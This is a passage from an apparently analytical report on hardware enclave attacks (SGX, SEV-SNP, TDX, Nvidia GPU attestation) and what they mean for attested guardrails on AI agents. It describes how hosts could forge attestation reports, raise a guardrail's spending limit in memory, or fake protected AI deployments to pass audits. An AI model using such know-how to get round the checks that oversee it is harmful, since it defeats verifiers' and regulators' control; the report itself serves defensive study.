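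ÆPIC Leak, from August 2022, didn't require the attacker to measure timing. When privileged software read certain addresses belonging to the interrupt controller, affected processors returned leftover data, which could include secrets from an enclave. Intel issued microcode again, but van Schaik and colleagues found that Intel had not promptly followed up with trusted computing base recovery. They used the delay to break SECRET, a blockchain network then worth about $150 million that used SGX to keep its contracts private. They registered their own server with the network and extracted a 32-byte seed shared by all its enclaves. With the seed they could decrypt the internal state of every contract, although they tested this only on their own transactions.

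The SECRET attack is the closest precedent here for fraud by a dishonest developer. The researchers owned the server, so they didn't have to break into a data centre, and the network accepted the server because it could still pass attestation.

Downfall, disclosed in August 2023 about a year after its discoverer reported it to Intel, exposed data from the registers that processors use to handle many values at once. Much cryptographic code uses these registers. An ordinary program on the same processor could carry out the attack without control of the host. Intel's microcode fix restricted how the processor speeds up one instruction, which tends to be most common in numerical programs. The company warned that the fix could make some workloads up to 50% slower.

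### Getting a fix onto the machine

Intel can't depend on the usual software updates to restore a verifier's trust in an enclave, because SGX treats the operating system as hostile. Motherboard makers instead distribute the new microcode in updates to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. A faulty BIOS update can damage a motherboard, so each maker has to check the update separately for each product.

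Van Schaik and colleagues tracked updates from six motherboard makers for six prominent SGX vulnerabilities. The makers took about 52 days after disclosure to release updates for half of their product lines. Owners then often had to install the update by hand, and the team suspects that many never did. A large cloud company manages its own machines and can presumably act faster, but the delay is a problem for any scheme that accepts reports from whatever hardware a developer owns.

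Whoever relies on the reports can refuse machines that lack the latest fix, but this shuts out honest users while they wait for an update. To keep its customers, CyberLink let its PowerDVD player, the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, accept machines whose attestation status was out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues were therefore able to use Foreshadow, years after Intel had fixed it, to extract attestation keys from vulnerable machines and then recover disc decryption keys from the player. A bank that accepts payments from attested agents would face the same choice each time a new flaw appeared. If it suspended every agent on an unpatched machine for two months, customers might reasonably go elsewhere.

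### The same weakness in confidential virtual machines

A virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP still shares a processor with the hypervisor. In July 2025 AMD disclosed a group of flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA). Researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich had found them while stress-testing the isolation in modern processors, according to The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025). A conference accepted the underlying study, *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2026), in 2025, but an embargo delayed its publication until May 2026.

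AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) describes how these attacks work. When a program requests data that should be in the cache, the processor may start the next steps before confirming that the data is there. If it is missing, those steps briefly receive the wrong data, possibly another program's. The processor then detects the error and repeats the work with the right values. The error leaves none of the usual traces in the cache, but the wrong data can change how long other instructions take, and an attacker may be able to infer the data from that timing.

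AMD acknowledged that a malicious hypervisor might be able to infer data used by a SEV-SNP virtual machine, but said an attacker would typically have to trigger the victim's code many times to extract data reliably. New microcode blocked this attack automatically, and AMD told customers to check the attestation report to confirm that the host had loaded it. The wider fix, which also covers ordinary software, can reduce performance, though AMD gave no figure. The flaw affected only one processor family, but that family included the server chips sold as Milan, Genoa and Bergamo.

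In November 2026 a team from ETH Zurich and Google published *SKYFALL*, which builds on TSA and showed that the fix had gaps. AMD's processors use a short hash of a memory address to guess where in the cache the data will be. According to *SKYFALL*, earlier attacks used hashes of the virtual addresses that programs see. The team found that the processor also makes such hashes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory, which gave attackers a way to reach data that ordinary instructions can't.

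The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the research team used control of the hypervisor to recover a protected virtual machine's saved register values. Registers hold the data a processor is working on. The values were still in the cache after the hypervisor made the virtual machine fail to start. The team also recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, decrypted AMD's microcode updates, and read protected memory used by the computer's firmware.

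To recover the disk key, the researchers changed the test machine's own kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real host could not make that change without altering the measurement, assuming the measurement covers the kernel. The researchers say a hypervisor could reach the right moment by other means, but the demonstration was easier than a real theft would have been. Recovering register values is stronger evidence because it contradicts a specific promise. According to an August 2026 primer on AMD SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's registers whenever the hypervisor takes over, and an attacker would have to break the cipher or compromise AMD's key management to defeat the protection. SKYFALL did neither, because it found the data where the processor had left it unencrypted.

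AMD's microcode for SKYFALL is dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attack became public. The company planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November, with fixes for embedded chips to follow, and told customers to get the BIOS update from their server's manufacturer. Some servers therefore probably still lacked the update when the details came out. A customer who had followed AMD's 2025 advice and checked for the TSA microcode would have been vulnerable to SKYFALL all along. An attestation report can show that a machine has a particular fix, but it can't reveal flaws that AMD has not yet found or announced.

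### What a leak means for a guardrail

Most of these attacks only read data and don't change the guardrail's code, so a spending limit that blocks a $1,000 payment will still block it while an attacker reads the enclave's memory. Plundervolt is the exception because it uses voltage faults to corrupt calculations. The platform measures code when it loads, so a fault that corrupts a later calculation would not show up in the measurement.

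Reading can still defeat a guardrail if the attacker reads a key. The consequences depend on which secret leaks.

| Leaked secret | What somebody can do with it |
|---|---|
| The platform's attestation key | Sign a report for any program, including a guardrail that never ran |
| The enclave's own signing key, as in the payment example | Sign payments directly, without the limits |
| An access token for an outside service | Use the service without passing through the guardrail |
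| The agent's private prompts or its users' data | Read or sell them, while the guardrail goes on working |

A leaked attestation key does the most damage. A developer with a stolen key could run the agent on an ordinary computer with no guardrail and send customers reports that pass every check. The verifier's random challenge would not expose this, because the developer could sign it with the stolen key.

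If the enclave's own signing key leaks, the damage is narrower but immediate. In the payment example, whoever holds the key can ignore the $500 limit, though a bank that keeps the daily total itself would still cap losses at $2,000 a day. Credentials that expire after one task, as Ganesan proposed for cloud agents, would also limit what a thief could use.

Patching the processor does not undo a leak. The manufacturer can revoke a leaked attestation key and a bank can register a new signing key, but private prompts that leaked stay exposed. Old attestation reports also become weaker evidence. Suppose a regulator has collected a year of reports as proof that a guardrail was always on, then learns that attackers could extract attestation keys during the last six months. The regulator can no longer tell genuine reports from forgeries unless it has a separate record of when each one arrived and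 from which machine.

### How difficult the attacks are

This record arguably makes enclaves look weaker than they are. Controlled-channel attacks, Plundervolt, ÆPIC Leak and SKYFALL all require control of the operating system or hypervisor. A criminal who rents a neighbouring virtual machine doesn't have that control, and a cloud employee who does would risk being caught and dismissed. On an ordinary server, that employee could simply read the memory. Even a flawed enclave therefore makes theft much harder.

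Manufacturers have also fixed most of these flaws, often before the public knew about them. Intel released microcode for Foreshadow months before disclosure, and AMD did the same for SKYFALL. AMD argues that some published attacks fall outside what it promised. In *SNPeek*, a bulletin about a toolkit for finding side channels in confidential virtual machines, AMD classes all the techniques the toolkit demonstrated as known, documented and out of scope. AMD recommends constant-time code and points to two features of its newer Zen 5 processors that reduce what a hypervisor can observe.

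That argument is fair for a program's own access patterns, which developers can at least partly control. It doesn't cover TSA or SKYFALL, where the processor exposed data no matter how carefully the developer wrote the program. AMD treated both as vulnerabilities and patched them.

An attacker's need to control the host is also less reassuring when the suspect is the developer. A developer who runs an agent on its own server already has that control and can attack the enclave unobserved for as long as it likes. A verifier is better protected if the developer rents the machine from a cloud company with no stake in the deception, provided the verifier can confirm where the enclave is running.

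Finding a new flaw of this kind takes expert researchers many months. It probably requires at least what RAND calls OC3, a team of about ten professionals. Exploiting a published flaw on an unpatched machine takes less work because the difficult research has already been published. The SKYFALL team released code with its paper, and van Schaik and colleagues used known flaws to attack both SECRET and PowerDVD.

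The assurance depends heavily on patching. If a verifier requires current microcode and newly issued keys, a developer with ordinary resources is unlikely to forge a report by these methods. A state agency, however, might know of a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't. Foreshadow stayed secret for seven months after its discoverers reported it, and Downfall for about a year. During those periods, verifiers had no reason to reject reports from vulnerable machines.

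### Intel retires SGX

In October 2026 Intel announced that its forthcoming Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to support SGX. The company will focus on TDX, which it plans to extend for cloud computing, business workloads and AI agents, but will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

The decision makes commercial sense, so it is not necessarily an admission that SGX failed on security. Customers can move existing software to TDX without rewriting it, and cloud companies already sell computing power as virtual machines.

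The change does not end leaks either. Like an SGX enclave, a TDX machine shares caches, predictors and a power supply with its host, and needs regular patches. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD together published more than 50 advisories in November 2026, covering over 200 vulnerabilities, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were not yet available.

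A bank could review the code for a guardrail such as a spending limit line by line in a small SGX enclave, but with TDX it normally has to trust a whole operating system as well. Current TDX machines also use an SGX enclave to sign their attestation reports, so a flaw that exposes SGX keys can undermine TDX reports for as long as those machines remain in service.

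## Attacks by whoever controls the host: AMD SEV and Intel TDX

A host that can only read an enclave's memory may steal a guardrail's keys, but the guardrail's rules stay in force. However, researchers with only software control of the host have also rewritten the memory of confidential virtual machines and made one program pass for another. Most of this work concerns AMD's SEV, which AMD has strengthened twice since 2016.

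### From encryption to integrity

The first version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypted each virtual machine's memory with its own key but left the registers exposed, so the hypervisor could read and change their contents whenever the virtual machine paused. SEV-ES (Encrypted State), from 2017, fixed this by keeping the saved registers in encrypted memory, as Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST*.

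Neither version stopped the hypervisor from rearranging the encrypted pages. A virtual machine numbers its own pages, and the hypervisor keeps the table that maps each one to a location in physical memory. In 2018 a team at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, exploited this in an attack called SEVered, using a test machine that ran a web server. They changed the table so that the server responded to a request for an ordinary web page by sending other parts of the machine's memory, which the processor had decrypted. By repeating the request, they could recover the machine's entire memory without breaking the encryption.

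SEV-SNP addresses this weakness with the Reverse Map Table. For each four-kilobyte page of physical memory, the table records who owns the page and the owner's page number for it. After looking up an address in the hypervisor's table, the processor checks the result against the Reverse Map Table and refuses access if the owner or the page number doesn't match. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes this as the answer to the remapping attacks that defeated SEV and SEV-ES.

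The hypervisor must not fill in the Reverse Map Table, so AMD uses the Platform Security Processor, a small co-processor that sits on the same chip and runs firmware signed by AMD. This processor also loads the encryption keys, measures each virtual machine at launch and signs the attestation reports. For each virtual machine, it keeps a protected page containing the measurement and the launch settings.

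If the customer allows debugging in the launch settings, the hypervisor can have the co-processor decrypt or overwrite the virtual machine's memory. Customers normally turn debugging off, and a verifier can confirm this from the attestation report. Most of SEV-SNP's guarantees therefore rest on the Reverse Map Table and on that one protected page for each machine.

### Stale data, false interrupts and forged microcode

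The Reverse Map Table controls who may write to a page, but it doesn't ensure that the latest write is kept. In 2023 a team led by researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, published CacheWarp. It showed that a malicious hypervisor could make the processor discard recent changes still in the cache, so the virtual machine carried on with old values. The team used this to log in to a test machine without a password and gain administrator rights on it.

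CacheWarp broke memory integrity, the central guarantee of SEV-SNP. AMD released a microcode fix for the affected SEV-SNP chips but not for older chips, whose versions of SEV never guaranteed integrity. The flaw matters for guardrails that keep a running record. For example, a spending guardrail that lost its latest update to the day's total could approve payments over the limit even though its code was unchanged.

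Heckler, an attack that a team at ETH Zurich published in 2024, used interrupts and needed no flaw in the memory protections. A hypervisor has to send interrupts to a virtual machine, for example to signal that data has arrived. Linux responded to certain interrupts by changing values that a running program was using, and the team used this to get past password checks. The attack worked on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Linux developers fixed it in the kernel that runs inside the virtual machine. If the measurement covers that kernel, a verifier can check for the fix by comparing hashes.

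Google's security researchers found a more basic flaw, CVE-2024-56161, which became public in February 2025. AMD's processors should accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but the signature check used an unsuitable hash function. With administrator rights on the host, the researchers could load their own microcode, which they demonstrated by making the processor's random number generator always return 4. Malicious microcode could undermine a protected machine and its attestation, since both depend on the processor carrying out instructions correctly. AMD sent customers a fix about seven weeks before the disclosure, along with firmware that let verifiers check for the fix.

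### A weak moment at start-up

The Reverse Map Table sits in ordinary memory, so it needs entries that protect the pages holding the table itself. Schlüter and Shinde (2025) point out in *RMPocalypse* that these entries can't protect the table while the co-processor is still creating them. AMD had added other barriers for this interval, but they were incomplete. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could undermine SEV-SNP's guarantees with a single write to the table.

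According to the *RMPocalypse* website, the flaw affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, all three processor generations that supported SEV-SNP at the time. AMD released fixes in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* lists the flaw's severity as 6.0 out of 10.

In February, AMD (2026) published a batch of flaws that included another in the table's start-up, which could expose or corrupt a virtual machine's memory. A separate flaw could let a privileged attacker downgrade the SEV firmware, which is a concern for any verifier that relies on firmware updates to fix old vulnerabilities.

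### Routes that the co-processor takes on trust

Four attacks published in 2026 share a deeper cause related to how the processor routes requests. A modern server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, which AMD calls Infinity Fabric. Routing settings determine whether a request goes to memory, a device or another part of the chip. On an ordinary server, the BIOS and hypervisor help choose these settings, and the owner trusts both.

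SEV-SNP treats the BIOS and hypervisor as hostile, but both could still change parts of the network's configuration. The co-processor relied on the network to deliver its reads and writes correctly. By interfering with that delivery, a host could make the co-processor finish its work without errors while the protections it was meant to set up were missing. The ETH Zurich researchers who found these attacks call them interconnect corruption attacks and explain them on a website, XCA.

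| Attack | What the attacker must control | What goes wrong | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | The co-processor's writes to the Reverse Map Table never arrive | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | The co-processor's writes change the chip's own control settings | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | The co-processor works from outdated data | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
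| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device, such as a graphics card | The co-processor's writes go to the device instead of memory | Zen 5 |

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe the earliest of the four. They replaced part of the BIOS on a test server, and SEV-SNP still switched on. AMD's design allows this because it places the BIOS outside the trusted computing base. The altered BIOS left some routing settings unlocked, which let the researchers keep a Reverse Map Table of their own choosing in place while the co-processor operated as if it had written a secure one. They forged attestation reports and enabled debugging on a protected machine.

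BreakFAST is a "confused deputy" attack, in which somebody with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. It didn't need an altered BIOS. The hypervisor wasn't allowed to change the chip's most sensitive settings, but the co-processor was, and the hypervisor could redirect the co-processor's writes to those settings. Giersfeld and colleagues report that their attacks took between 1 and 25 milliseconds, always succeeded and required no knowledge of the victim. They attribute the vulnerability to the adjustable routes and to the co-processor's use of its highest privileges even for tasks that don't require them.

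In the Staleus attack, the co-processor reads outdated data from the right place. Processor cores keep recent changes in their caches, and the network normally makes these visible to the co-processor. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) explains that a hypervisor could turn this off for the co-processor, and that the main cores could then overwrite the co-processor's own updates. Schlüter and Shinde used the mismatch to enable debugging, insert code into a protected machine and bias its random number generator.

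Mior became public in November 2026. The researchers diverted the co-processor's start-up writes to a graphics card. They used a graphics card because it could return the written values, which they believe the co-processor reads back to check. This left part of the real Reverse Map Table uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself. The researchers then enabled debugging on a virtual machine configured to forbid it, and read and changed its memory. The Hacker News reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts across two test runs. In a second experiment, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software.

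All the Mior tests ran on one Zen 5 chip, an EPYC 9135, with a BIOS that the team had modified. The 1,000 successes show only that the attack is reliable on that set-up. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be vulnerable but had no suitable machines to test. The attack needs a device such as a graphics card, which servers that run AI models usually contain already, so XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls it a software-only attack.

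### Fixes and severity scores

AMD declined to fix a physical attack on SEV-SNP, but it accepted that these software attacks were ones the design should prevent. AMD learned of Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus in August and September 2025, and sent server makers firmware for all three between 26 November and 15 December. The details became public between April and August 2026, so a careful operator had months to update.

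Mior is a separate flaw, and the firmware that stopped Fabricked didn't stop it. AMD dates its new SEV firmware for Mior to 12 August 2026. The company planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in December, after the attack became public, and fixes for embedded chips were due even later. As with earlier fixes, waiting for server manufacturers to release BIOS updates adds more delay.

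AMD's severity scores are lower than one might expect for attacks that defeat the whole design. *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (AMD, 2026) gives Fabricked 5.9 out of 10. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives Staleus 4.0 and describes it as requiring precise timing, although the researchers report that it always succeeded. AMD (2026) rates the more serious of the two BreakFAST flaws higher, at 8.5, because it might let an attacker run code on the co-processor.

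This is partly because the scoring system gives a flaw a lower severity score when the attacker needs administrator rights to exploit it. That makes sense for a company worried about outsiders, but the scores understate the problem for a bank that wants to check up on a host, because the bank should assume that the host has those rights.

AMD's bulletins are more useful for the minimum firmware versions they list, which a verifier can require in an attestation report. AMD ties each signing key to both the chip and its firmware version, so an outdated machine can't simply claim a higher version number. By enforcing these minimums, the bank can reject machines that are still vulnerable to a known attack. The bank had no such defence against Mior until AMD produced a fix, and the researchers doubt that Mior was the last attack of its kind. According to XCA, the network's configuration spans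 dozens of components, which interact in too many ways to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale.

### Intel's shorter record

TDX uses a software module, signed by Intel, that runs on the main processor and stands between the hypervisor and the protected machines. It does not rely on a separate security co-processor, so Staleus doesn't apply to it, according to Staleus's discoverers.

Intel's TDX module contains a defence against hosts that step through a virtual machine one instruction at a time, as attackers did with SGX. In 2024 researchers at the University of Lübeck published TDXdown, which got around the defence by distorting the timing measurements it relied on. They also found a second way to count a protected program's instructions, and used it to attack cryptographic signing keys. Intel updated the module to stop the first technique, but protection against the second depends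 largely on careful programming.

Unlike Mior, TDXdown didn't let the host rewrite a protected machine or forge its report. But this comparison may make Intel look more secure than it is. Schlüter and colleagues originally wanted to examine how both Intel and AMD check the internal network's configuration. They gave up on Intel because its mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, and turned to AMD, which had published documentation and source code. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) leaves open whether Intel and Arm chips have similar flaws. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged TDX reports in *DDRop*, using physical access. A verifier has some reason to prefer TDX against a host limited to software, but the lack of a published equivalent to Mior doesn't prove that none exists.

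### What debug access and forged reports do to a guardrail

Suppose the company in the payment example ran its agent on its own vulnerable server.

With debug access, the company could wait until the bank had checked the report and then change the $500 limit in memory to $50,000. The measurement would not change, because the co-processor takes it at launch. The altered guardrail would keep signing payments with the registered key. The company could also read that key from memory and bypass the guardrail.

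An attacker who could forge the measurement would not need to run the published guardrail. They could run a different program that presents the guardrail's hash, registers its own key with the bank and approves everything. Recomputing the hash from the public source code wouldn't reveal the substitution, because the result would match the hash in the forged report.

The genuine co-processor signs such a report with its own key, so AMD has no stolen attestation key to revoke. Instead, AMD has to fix the firmware, and verifiers have to reject reports from older versions. The attacker also needs the vulnerable machine to produce these false reports, whereas a stolen key can be used anywhere.

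More elaborate designs for agents fail in the same way. Omega's security proof assumes sound attestation, and Omega's planned barrier between the agents and their policy engine relies on privilege levels whose permissions the processor stores in the Reverse Map Table. An agent confined inside the machine could not carry out these attacks by itself, because they require control of the hypervisor, but a hostile host could remove the barrier for it.

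Limits that the bank enforces itself, such as its own daily total, would survive.

### Would a cloud provider attack its own customer?

Cloud companies have good reasons not to use any of these attacks. A company caught using one could lose customers worth far more than any stolen data. Fabricked or Mior would also require staff to install altered firmware on production servers, where colleagues might notice. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine to keep patients' records private can reasonably rely on these incentives, because it has a contract with the provider and both want the records to stay secret.

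An intruder has no such reputation to protect. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers exploited a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory from inside a virtual machine. Reading a host's memory is less than full control of its hypervisor, but the case shows that outsiders can reach a host even when its provider has good intentions. Memory encryption is useful against this kind of intruder.

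The argument from reputation fails when the host is the party that the guardrail is supposed to constrain. A developer that runs agents on its own servers may profit from weakening the guardrail, and no customer is renting the machine who might complain. The ETH Zurich team has published code for its attacks, so one capable professional (RAND's OC2 level) could probably repeat them on a server without the fixes. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models and run large clouds, so when they host their own agents, there is no independent provider to rely on.

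Renting from an unrelated cloud company helps, but the provider still has less incentive to be honest than in the hospital's case. The developer pays the provider, while the bank or regulator that relies on the report may have no contract with the provider. Helping to produce a false report would benefit the provider's customer and harm a third party. I would still expect a large provider to refuse because of the legal risk, but its promise of confidentiality to the developer does not protect the bank.

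The type of rental also affects the risk. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers restrict firmware changes even when a customer rents a whole physical server, which would hinder Fabricked and Mior. BreakFAST and Staleus needed only control of the hypervisor, which a customer who rents a whole server usually has. The bank is therefore safer if the agent runs in a virtual machine on a hypervisor that the developer doesn't control. A SEV-SNP report doesn't show who operates the hypervisor. It can identify the chip, but the bank would need the provider to confirm that the chip is in one of the provider's servers and that the developer doesn't control the host.

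## Attacks on the memory bus by someone with physical access

A developer that keeps an agent's server in its own building can open the case. The usual target of a physical attack is the memory bus, the wires that carry an enclave's encrypted data between the processor and the memory modules. Since 2019, researchers have watched or altered this traffic using interposers, small circuit boards fitted between the processor and its memory. They have used interposers to steal attestation keys from machines that had every available update.

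### Why newer enclaves have weaker memory encryption

The first versions of SGX protected memory thoroughly. The processor attached a check value to every block it stored to detect changes, and kept a version number to recognise old copies. The version numbers were also stored in ordinary memory, so the processor protected them with a tree of further numbers whose top never left the chip. An attacker could not put back an old block undetected without also changing the top of the tree inside the processor.

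The drawback was that SGX could then protect at most 93.5 MB, and an enclave that needed more had to wait while the operating system swapped encrypted pages in and out (Lee, Jung and colleagues, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, 2019). A confidential virtual machine needs gigabytes. AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and the later server version of SGX all adopted lighter encryption so that they could cover large memories (Wilke, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, 2025). For SGX, the change raised the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*).

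The lighter encryption lacks freshness. It is also deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (the encrypted form). Suppose the guardrail in the payment example keeps the day's running total at one address. In this toy version, short codes stand for the ciphertexts.

| Event | Total the guardrail stores | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
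| Reset at midnight | $0 | 8C41 |
| First payment | $500 | 2F9A |
| Second payment | $1,000 | D07E |
| Reset at midnight | $0 | 8C41 |

Someone watching the bus can't decrypt 8C41, but when they see it again, they can tell that the total has returned to its earlier value. If they know the total was $0 the first time, they know it is $0 again. Encryption that mixed in a new value at each write would have produced a different code on the second night.

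The lack of freshness checks allows a more active attack. After the second payment, an attacker puts 8C41 back into memory. The processor decrypts it to $0 without raising an error, because it is a genuine ciphertext for that address, and the guardrail approves another $2,000 of payments. An early SGX chip would have detected the outdated version number.

Manufacturers knew about these weaknesses and added access rules to compensate. SGX and TDX stop the host's software from reading or writing the encrypted data, and SEV-SNP stops it from writing. But the processor enforces these rules only on requests that pass through it, so they don't stop someone connected directly to the memory bus. Wilke concludes that such encryption is enough on its own only against an attacker who gets a single snapshot of memory, for example by stealing a module.

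### From $170,000 of equipment to $159 of parts

Lee and colleagues' Membuster attack worked on an SGX machine with the older, stronger encryption because it read memory addresses rather than data. Processors send addresses unencrypted because standard memory modules cannot decrypt them. From the pattern of addresses in a single run, the team recovered most of the confidential data in two programs, a spell-checker and a database cache. In a survey of suppliers, the most capable equipment the team found cost $170,000, and defenders of enclaves later cited that figure to argue that such attacks were impractical. The survey also found analysers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, within the $10,000 budget that RAND gives a lone professional hacker (OC2).

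BadRAM, from 2024, required much less equipment. The researchers made a memory module give the processor false information about itself, so that two addresses led to the same stored data and AMD's protections covered only one of them. They could then fake SEV-SNP attestation reports and insert backdoors into protected virtual machines. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes their estimate that the equipment costs less than $10. Wilke, one of the researchers, notes that SGX and TDX resisted the attack because they check for duplicate addresses when the machine starts.

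In September 2025 the same research group got past such checks with Battering RAM, an interposer that manipulates signals on the bus. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, said the module cost less than 50 euros and could reach protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. That month, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that read traffic on the bus without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted an SGX attestation key with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, an older generation.

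In October 2025, the WireTap team extended its method to DDR5, the current generation of memory, in an attack that Chuang and colleagues call TEE.fail. The team watched for repeated ciphertexts while an Intel machine signed a report, and recovered the secret key piece by piece from that single signature. The machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's own checks rated it fully trusted. With the key, the team could sign false SGX and TDX reports on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

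TEE.fail also worked on AMD's newest servers. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 processors that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but the ciphertext remains visible on the bus. The attack recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. OpenSSL's signing code already used constant-time execution, the standard precaution against side channels.

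TEE.fail used bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down to suit old laboratory instruments, which somebody might notice. DDRop, published in September 2026, runs at full speed on a board that De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker can install in minutes. The parts cost $159 per board when ordered for ten, excluding labour and research. Once the board is installed, an attacker who controls the host's software can do everything else remotely.

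DDRop exploits the lack of freshness by making the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor later reads the old value instead of the new one. On TDX, the researchers used this to control how their own virtual machine's memory was mapped, and then replaced the virtual machine's measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's software signed the false measurement as usual. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

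| Attack | Equipment | Access required | Hardware attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2019) | $170,000 to buy, or from $6,500 a month | Interposer fitted before start-up | Early SGX | Private data inferred from memory addresses |
| BadRAM (2024) | Under $10 | Brief access to the memory modules | SEV-SNP | Forged reports and backdoors |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Interposer on the motherboard | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
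| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Interposer on the motherboard | SGX with DDR4 | Stolen attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Interposer and control of the operating system | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Stolen Intel attestation keys; signing keys taken from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the host's software | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Forged TDX measurements |

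BadRAM was the cheapest of the six attacks, so the price has not fallen steadily. The more important change is that a few hundred dollars of equipment can now produce a false attestation report from current hardware, whereas in 2019 an expensive analyser gave hints about a program's data. The parts for TEE.fail and DDRop fit within the $1,000 budget that RAND allows a hobbyist (OC1). Designing the boards took specialists, but both teams have published their designs, and Chuang and colleagues argue that a hobbyist with tweezers and a soldering iron can build theirs. Using such a board still takes considerable knowledge of processors, so OC2 is probably a fairer estimate of the attacker required.

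### Running AI without protection while passing Nvidia's checks

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia sells some that protect their own data and sign their own attestation reports. These GPUs work with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, so a careful user checks two reports, one for the GPU and one for the virtual machine.

Chuang and colleagues tested this arrangement using dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running existing software in TDX with few changes. They signed a false TDX report with a stolen Intel key, which made an unprotected machine look like a protected one. They then took an attestation report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presented it as if the GPU were in their machine.

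The deception worked on a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine code and results) and a chat interface for a language model, both built with dstack. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without any enclave protection. The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia report, so they did not need to steal a key from the GPU. A user relies on a confidential virtual machine to show that the attested GPU is the one doing the work, but here there was no such machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the team calling these machines the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's system.

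A customer of an AI agent who checked both reports could not tell that the operator was able to read every prompt, switch off the guardrail or replace the model with a cheaper one. A provider could use the same deception against the audits that Schnabl and colleagues proposed, and claim an audited model's score for any other model.

### Are physical attacks the manufacturers' problem?

Intel and AMD both hold that their security guarantees do not cover these attacks. Responding to the October 2025 research in *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that it still considers them out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix and gave the same reason.

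Their position is partly reasonable, because both companies designed these products for data centres, where the operator is supposed to keep intruders away from the machines. A processor also has limited means of defending the rest of the computer. A commenter on a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that such a defence would need anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, the dedicated devices that banks and others use to store keys.

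Schneier (2025) disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to address. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, whose technicians and contractors can reach the servers. They add that somebody could plant an interposer while a server is in transit, or a government could use its legal powers to demand access. KU Leuven likewise mentions maintenance staff and the kind of state surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed.

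The manufacturers' position is workable for a hospital that rents a machine from a large cloud company. The Ritual engineer's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. It calls an interposer attack "loud" because somebody has to bring in equipment, fit it to a live server and recover the data, and colleagues may notice. The post says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, while a report that Schneier quotes calls it a three-minute attack. Either would fit within a routine maintenance visit, so protection depends heavily on how well the data centre supervises its own staff.

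States are harder to rule out as attackers. The same post argues that a government would prefer a quiet legal demand to a break-in, and notes that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and require the recipient to keep the demand secret. Forcing a company to attack its own servers would probably require a different legal power, and Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says it is unclear whether governments could force a company to do this.

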